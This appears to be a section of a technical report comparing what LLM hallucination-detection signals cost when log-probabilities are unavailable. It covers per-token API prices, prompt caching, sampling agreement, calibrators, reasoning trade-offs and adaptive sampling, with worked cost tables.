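Nobody outside the provider can directly measure the lost accuracy on a model that returns no log-probabilities, so most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models that are much weaker than the ones people pay for.

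The closest evidence for commercial systems comes from Wang and Stengel-Eskin's tests on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In those tests, the losses from switching to agreement among samples were close to the 0.03 in OpenHalDet, so a similar loss is plausible for commercial models that answer short factual questions directly.

The figure is less likely to hold for models that reason at length before answering, because reasoning makes the final answer's probability less informative but seems to leave agreement among samples reliable. If a provider withheld only the final answer's log-probabilities for such models, users might lose less accuracy than these comparisons suggest, or none if they already sample several answers.

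## What the substitutes cost

Agreement among samples is the natural substitute for log-probabilities on models that reason before they answer, but it takes the most compute on those models because every sample repeats the reasoning.

### The cost of one checked answer

API providers charge per token, with separate prices for input and output. They bill reasoning tokens as output even when the user can't see them, as eesel AI's *OpenAI API pricing in 2026* notes. Most also give a discount on cached input, which is a prompt (or the beginning of one) that the model has processed recently. The cost of an answer and its check is

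cost = N × p_in + (V + R) × p_out + k × (N × p_cached + (V + R) × p_out) + S

where N is the number of tokens in the prompt, V the visible tokens in the answer, R the reasoning tokens, k the number of further samples and S the cost of any second model. The p's are prices per token. Without caching, p_in replaces p_cached.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol in September 2026 at $2 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A 3,000-token prompt with a 200-token answer and no reasoning costs $0.008, of which $0.006 is for input and $0.002 for output. Ten further samples bring the total to $0.088 without caching. With the prompt cached, each further sample costs $0.0026 and the total is $0.034.

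Storing the prompt in the cache adds $0.0015, for a total of $0.0355, because OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price for tokens it writes to the cache on recent models. Prompts under 1,024 tokens don't qualify for caching. Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching* lists similar terms for Anthropic, where cache reads cost 90% less than ordinary input and writes cost 25% more, but developers have to set up caching themselves.

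By 21 November, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list included GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol but not GPT-6 Sol. The newer versions have the same input and output prices as GPT-6 Sol, but their cached input price is $0.10, which would reduce the $0.034 cost to $0.031.

Reasoning changes the result much more. If the model uses 2,000 reasoning tokens per answer, one answer costs $0.028, and adding ten cached samples brings the total to $0.254. Caching saves 61% of the total without reasoning but only 18% with it, because the discount applies only to the prompt. Output makes up 79% of the cost of a reasoned answer, and the model must generate it again for each sample. Even if cached input were free, the total would still be $0.248.

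### Prices and waiting times for each signal

The table applies the formula to the main signals, in dollars per 1,000 answers. It uses the same prompt, answer and September prices, assumes caching works, and leaves out cache-write charges and the cost of grouping answers. The waiting times are for answers without reasoning, and assume that a model takes one second to start and then writes 100 tokens per second, so the answer itself takes three seconds. Further samples start when the first answer is complete.

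| Signal | Further calls | Cost, no reasoning | Cost, 2,000 reasoning tokens | Added wait, parallel | Added wait, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the answer | 0 | $8.00 | Not returned | None | None |
| Confidence stated in the same reply | 0 | $8.15 | $28.15 | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| P(True), in a follow-up request | 1 | $9.11 | $34.51 | 1 s | 1 s |
| Confidence stated in a follow-up request | 1 | $9.25 | $49.25 | 1 s | 1 s |
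| Verdict of GPT-6 Luna | 1 | $8.33 | $28.33 | 1 s | 1 s |
| Answer from a second model at the same price | 1 | $16.00 | $56.00 | None | 3 s |
| Full distribution, requested five times | 4 | $21.40 | $121.40 | 4 s | 15 s |
| Agreement among 5 further answers | 5 | $21.00 | $141.00 | 3 s | 15 s |
| Agreement among 10 further answers | 10 | $34.00 | $254.00 | 3 s | 30 s |
| SelfCheckGPT, 20 samples, Luna as judge | 180 | $64.48 | $484.48 | 4 s | 220 s |
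| Calibrator or surrogate on own hardware | 0 | $8.00 + hosting | $28.00 + hosting | One pass of a small model | One pass of a small model |

A confidence statement takes about 15 tokens, which adds 2% to the cost of an answer without reasoning. Asking for it in a follow-up request adds 16%, because the model has to reread the prompt and its answer. The P(True) follow-up needs reasoning switched off, and the table assumes that the cached prompt can't be reused after this change. Asking for a full distribution adds 60 tokens to each reply. The SelfCheckGPT row assumes that the answer has eight sentences and that Luna compares each one with 20 samples. These 160 comparisons cost less than two of the samples because Luna is so cheap.

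Parallel calls keep the wait short but can miss the cache. If a program sends eleven identical requests at once, probably none will find the prompt in the cache, because no earlier request has stored it. OpenAI would then bill each one at the write price, for a total of $0.1045, more than without caching. To avoid this, the program can wait for the first answer before sending the rest, as in the table. It can also start with what OpenAI calls a prewarm request, which stores the prompt without generating any output, and then send all eleven together. The samples then add almost no wait, and the total is $0.036 if OpenAI bills the prewarm request as an ordinary cache write. Caching also shortens the delay before the first token by up to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*.

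Reasoning makes waiting a bigger problem. At the same speed, a reasoned answer takes 23 seconds, and generating ten more takes another 23 seconds in parallel or nearly four minutes one after another. A parallel check finishes only when its slowest sample does. If one reply in ten takes more than 40 seconds, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten samples will. Developers can pay for faster output, but OpenAI's Ultrafast mode costs six times the standard price on GPT-6.1 Sol.

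Checks cost less when the results aren't needed immediately. OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists half-price rates for its Batch service, which would suit a company that audits stored answers overnight.

### Costs outside the token bill

Grouping ten answers by meaning takes up to 45 comparisons. At about 450 tokens each, Luna can make them for $0.002, or 6% of the $0.034 that the ten samples cost. Embeddings cost even less. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes a version of semantic entropy that groups answers when the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.75. OpenAI's cheapest embedding model, at $0.02 per million tokens, would process ten 200-token answers for $0.00004. For most users, this saving is too small to justify the risk, since embeddings can miss a conflict over a single date.

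A trained calibrator replaces the cost per answer with a fixed cost. If a company rents one graphics processor for $2 an hour, it pays $1,440 a month. Ten cached samples add $0.026 to an answer without reasoning, so the calibrator becomes cheaper than sampling at about 55,000 answers a month, or about 6,400 with reasoning. A small model may need only part of a processor, which would lower both figures. Hayes and colleagues released a text-only version of Pinocchio with 0.8 billion parameters, a tenth the size of the main model, and report that it keeps 99% of the main model's AUROC.

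Labelling is likely to cost more than computing. Training Pinocchio took two to three hours on four processors, which would cost at most $24 at the same assumed price. It used 32,419 labelled responses, though 5,000 gave 96% of the full performance and 2,000 gave 91%. If a person needs three minutes to check an answer, labelling 2,000 responses takes 100 hours, and labelling the 100 needed to recalibrate the released model takes five hours.

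Training a surrogate to imitate the target requires the target's answers but no labels. The method of Cui and colleagues requires about 1,500 answers, which would cost about $4.40 without reasoning and $34 with it if the prompts and answers were like those in the example. The developer then has to host the surrogate.

Sampling also counts against rate limits. An application that handles 100 questions a minute sends 1,100 requests a minute if it adds ten samples to each. OpenAI returns an error when traffic rises too quickly, and the program has to wait before trying again. If an application sends the same prompt more than about 15 times a minute, some requests can go to machines that haven't cached it, so a burst of 20 samples may cost more than the formula gives.

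When people review the doubtful answers, their time can cost far more than any of these methods. For an illustrative medical advice service, Hayes and colleagues assumed $25 for a physician's review, $10 for a nurse's and $0.50 for an automatic reply. Using Pinocchio's scores to decide who reviewed each answer cut the modelled cost of 1,006 questions from $25,150 to $11,654, though 26 wrong answers went out automatically. The costs are assumed and the questions come from a benchmark, but the saving of about $13 per question is more than 50 times the price of ten reasoned samples. A company with reviewers this expensive should choose the signal that ranks answers best, almost regardless of its token cost.

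### Switching off reasoning or changing model

A developer can also get log-probabilities back by switching reasoning off, where the model allows it. On GPT-6 Sol, an answer with log-probabilities costs $0.008, while a reasoned answer with ten samples costs $0.254. However, answers may be less accurate without reasoning. If the share of wrong answers rises by five percentage points, the $0.246 saved per answer is worth it only when an error costs less than about $5, assuming that log-probabilities and sampling catch the same share of errors.

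The loss depends on the task. It may be small on factual questions, where reasoning made little difference to accuracy in Yoon and colleagues' tests. Maths and other multi-step problems usually benefit much more from reasoning, so the loss there could be large.

P(True) may be a compromise. The model answers with reasoning on, and the program then sends the follow-up request with reasoning off. The check adds about $0.0065, compared with $0.226 for ten samples. But a model that needed reasoning to find the answer may be unable to judge it without reasoning, so the check needs testing on labelled examples first.

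Switching to another model costs little in token charges. At OpenAI's September list prices, the example answer costs $0.0076 on GPT-4.1, $0.0105 on GPT-5.4, and only $0.0004 on GPT-6 Luna, which apparently returns log-probabilities when reasoning is off. GPT-4.1 may not remain available for long, because OpenAI had marked its fine-tuned versions as deprecated by November.

An older or smaller model usually makes more mistakes, and a better error signal may not make up for them. Suppose the current model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and a text-only check catches 60% of those, leaving 40. If the older or smaller model gets 150 wrong, a log-probability check has to catch 110 of them, or 73%, to leave the same number. An AUROC advantage of 0.03, the typical gap between log-probabilities and agreement among samples, is unlikely to raise the catch rate that much without more false alarms.

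A cheaper model can still be useful for easy questions. If Luna answers every question and the program sends the 30% whose answers have the lowest likelihood to GPT-6 Sol with reasoning, the average cost is $0.0088 per question, compared with $0.028 for using Sol on all of them. Wrong answers that Luna gives a high likelihood would never reach Sol, so the developer has to measure how common they are.

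### Taking fewer samples

Paying for more samples does not always improve a reliability score. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) varied the number of sampled answers from 3 to 20 and found no consistent rise in AUROC across datasets and methods. In its tests of GPT-5.4 on SQuAD, a set of reading questions, four scores based on the meanings of sampled answers had AUROCs between 0.481 and 0.556, while a score based on top-k log-probabilities had 0.736. On summaries of financial documents, the best meaning-based score beat it, 0.722 to 0.562. A developer should therefore check that a few samples help before paying for more.

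Where sampling does help, a program can save money by drawing more answers only for questions whose estimate is still uncertain. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) does this for semantic entropy. The program starts with a range of possible distributions over meanings and updates it after every sample. It uses this range to compute the expected entropy and the variance of that estimate, and stops sampling once the variance is low enough. Ten identical answers leave little doubt that the entropy is low, but if the answers differ in meaning, the program needs more samples.

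On average across datasets, the method needed 59% as many samples as ordinary semantic entropy to match its AUROC. At that rate, about six samples would replace ten, and the cost of a checked answer with reasoning would fall from $0.254 to $0.161.

However, the method uses log-probabilities. If a model has produced "Paris" with a probability of 0.6 and "It's Paris" with a probability of 0.2, these two samples are enough to show that their shared meaning has a probability of at least 0.8. Ciosek and colleagues say that this constraint is key to their good results. A version without the constraint needs only text, but they don't report the same saving for that version.

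Their results with fixed numbers of samples show how many more samples a user who sees only the text might need. The table averages AUROC over three open-weight models and four sets of questions.

| Estimate of semantic entropy | Uses log-probabilities | 2 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting answers | No | 0.677 | 0.765 |
| Adding up answer probabilities | Yes | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Bayesian method | Yes | 0.749 | 0.781 |

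Two samples with the Bayesian method did nearly as well as five samples with counting. The three extra samples cost $0.008 without reasoning and $0.068 with it. Log-probabilities account for only part of the difference, because the Bayesian method also learned from 200 training questions how many meanings to expect. With two samples, simply adding up probabilities beat counting by much less than the Bayesian method did, and with five samples it did worse than counting.

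Users who see only text can stop sampling when the first few answers agree. Suppose that for 70% of questions, a model gives the same answer every time it is sampled. For each of the others, it gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows the results of stopping if the first few samples are unanimous and otherwise drawing ten in total.

| Rule | Average samples | Cost per 1,000 answers, with reasoning | Uncertain questions that look unanimous |
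|---|---|---|---|
| Always draw ten | 10 | $254 | 1% |
| Stop if the first five agree | 6.4 | $172 | 8% |
| Stop if the first three agree | 4.6 | $132 | 24% |

Stopping after five samples keeps most of the saving and detects modestly fewer uncertain questions. Stopping after three saves another $40 but misses about a quarter of the uncertain questions. Either rule requires waiting for a second round of samples whenever the first ones disagree.

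A program can also use a signal that takes little compute to decide which answers to check by sampling. Stated confidence is a poor choice if its values bunch together. In the earlier example of a model that always stated 95% or 85%, sampling only the answers at 85% would cut the number of samples by 81% but leave 180 of the 300 wrong answers without a second check. A calibrator or the likelihood of a short answer usually separates right answers from wrong ones better.

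In *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026) try to estimate uncertainty before the model has finished its answer. Their first method stops generation early, once the highest token scores seen so far have stopped changing. It uses raw logits because softmax removes their overall size, but even an API that returns log-probabilities doesn't return raw logits.

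Their second method, MetaUE, uses only the prompt. A small network learns to predict the first method's scores, and in several of their tests it performed almost as well as methods that need a full answer. A developer with a text-only API could train a similar network on agreement scores from past questions, then sample several answers only when the network predicts disagreement. Because the network doesn't use the answer, it would give a right and a wrong answer to the same question the same score.
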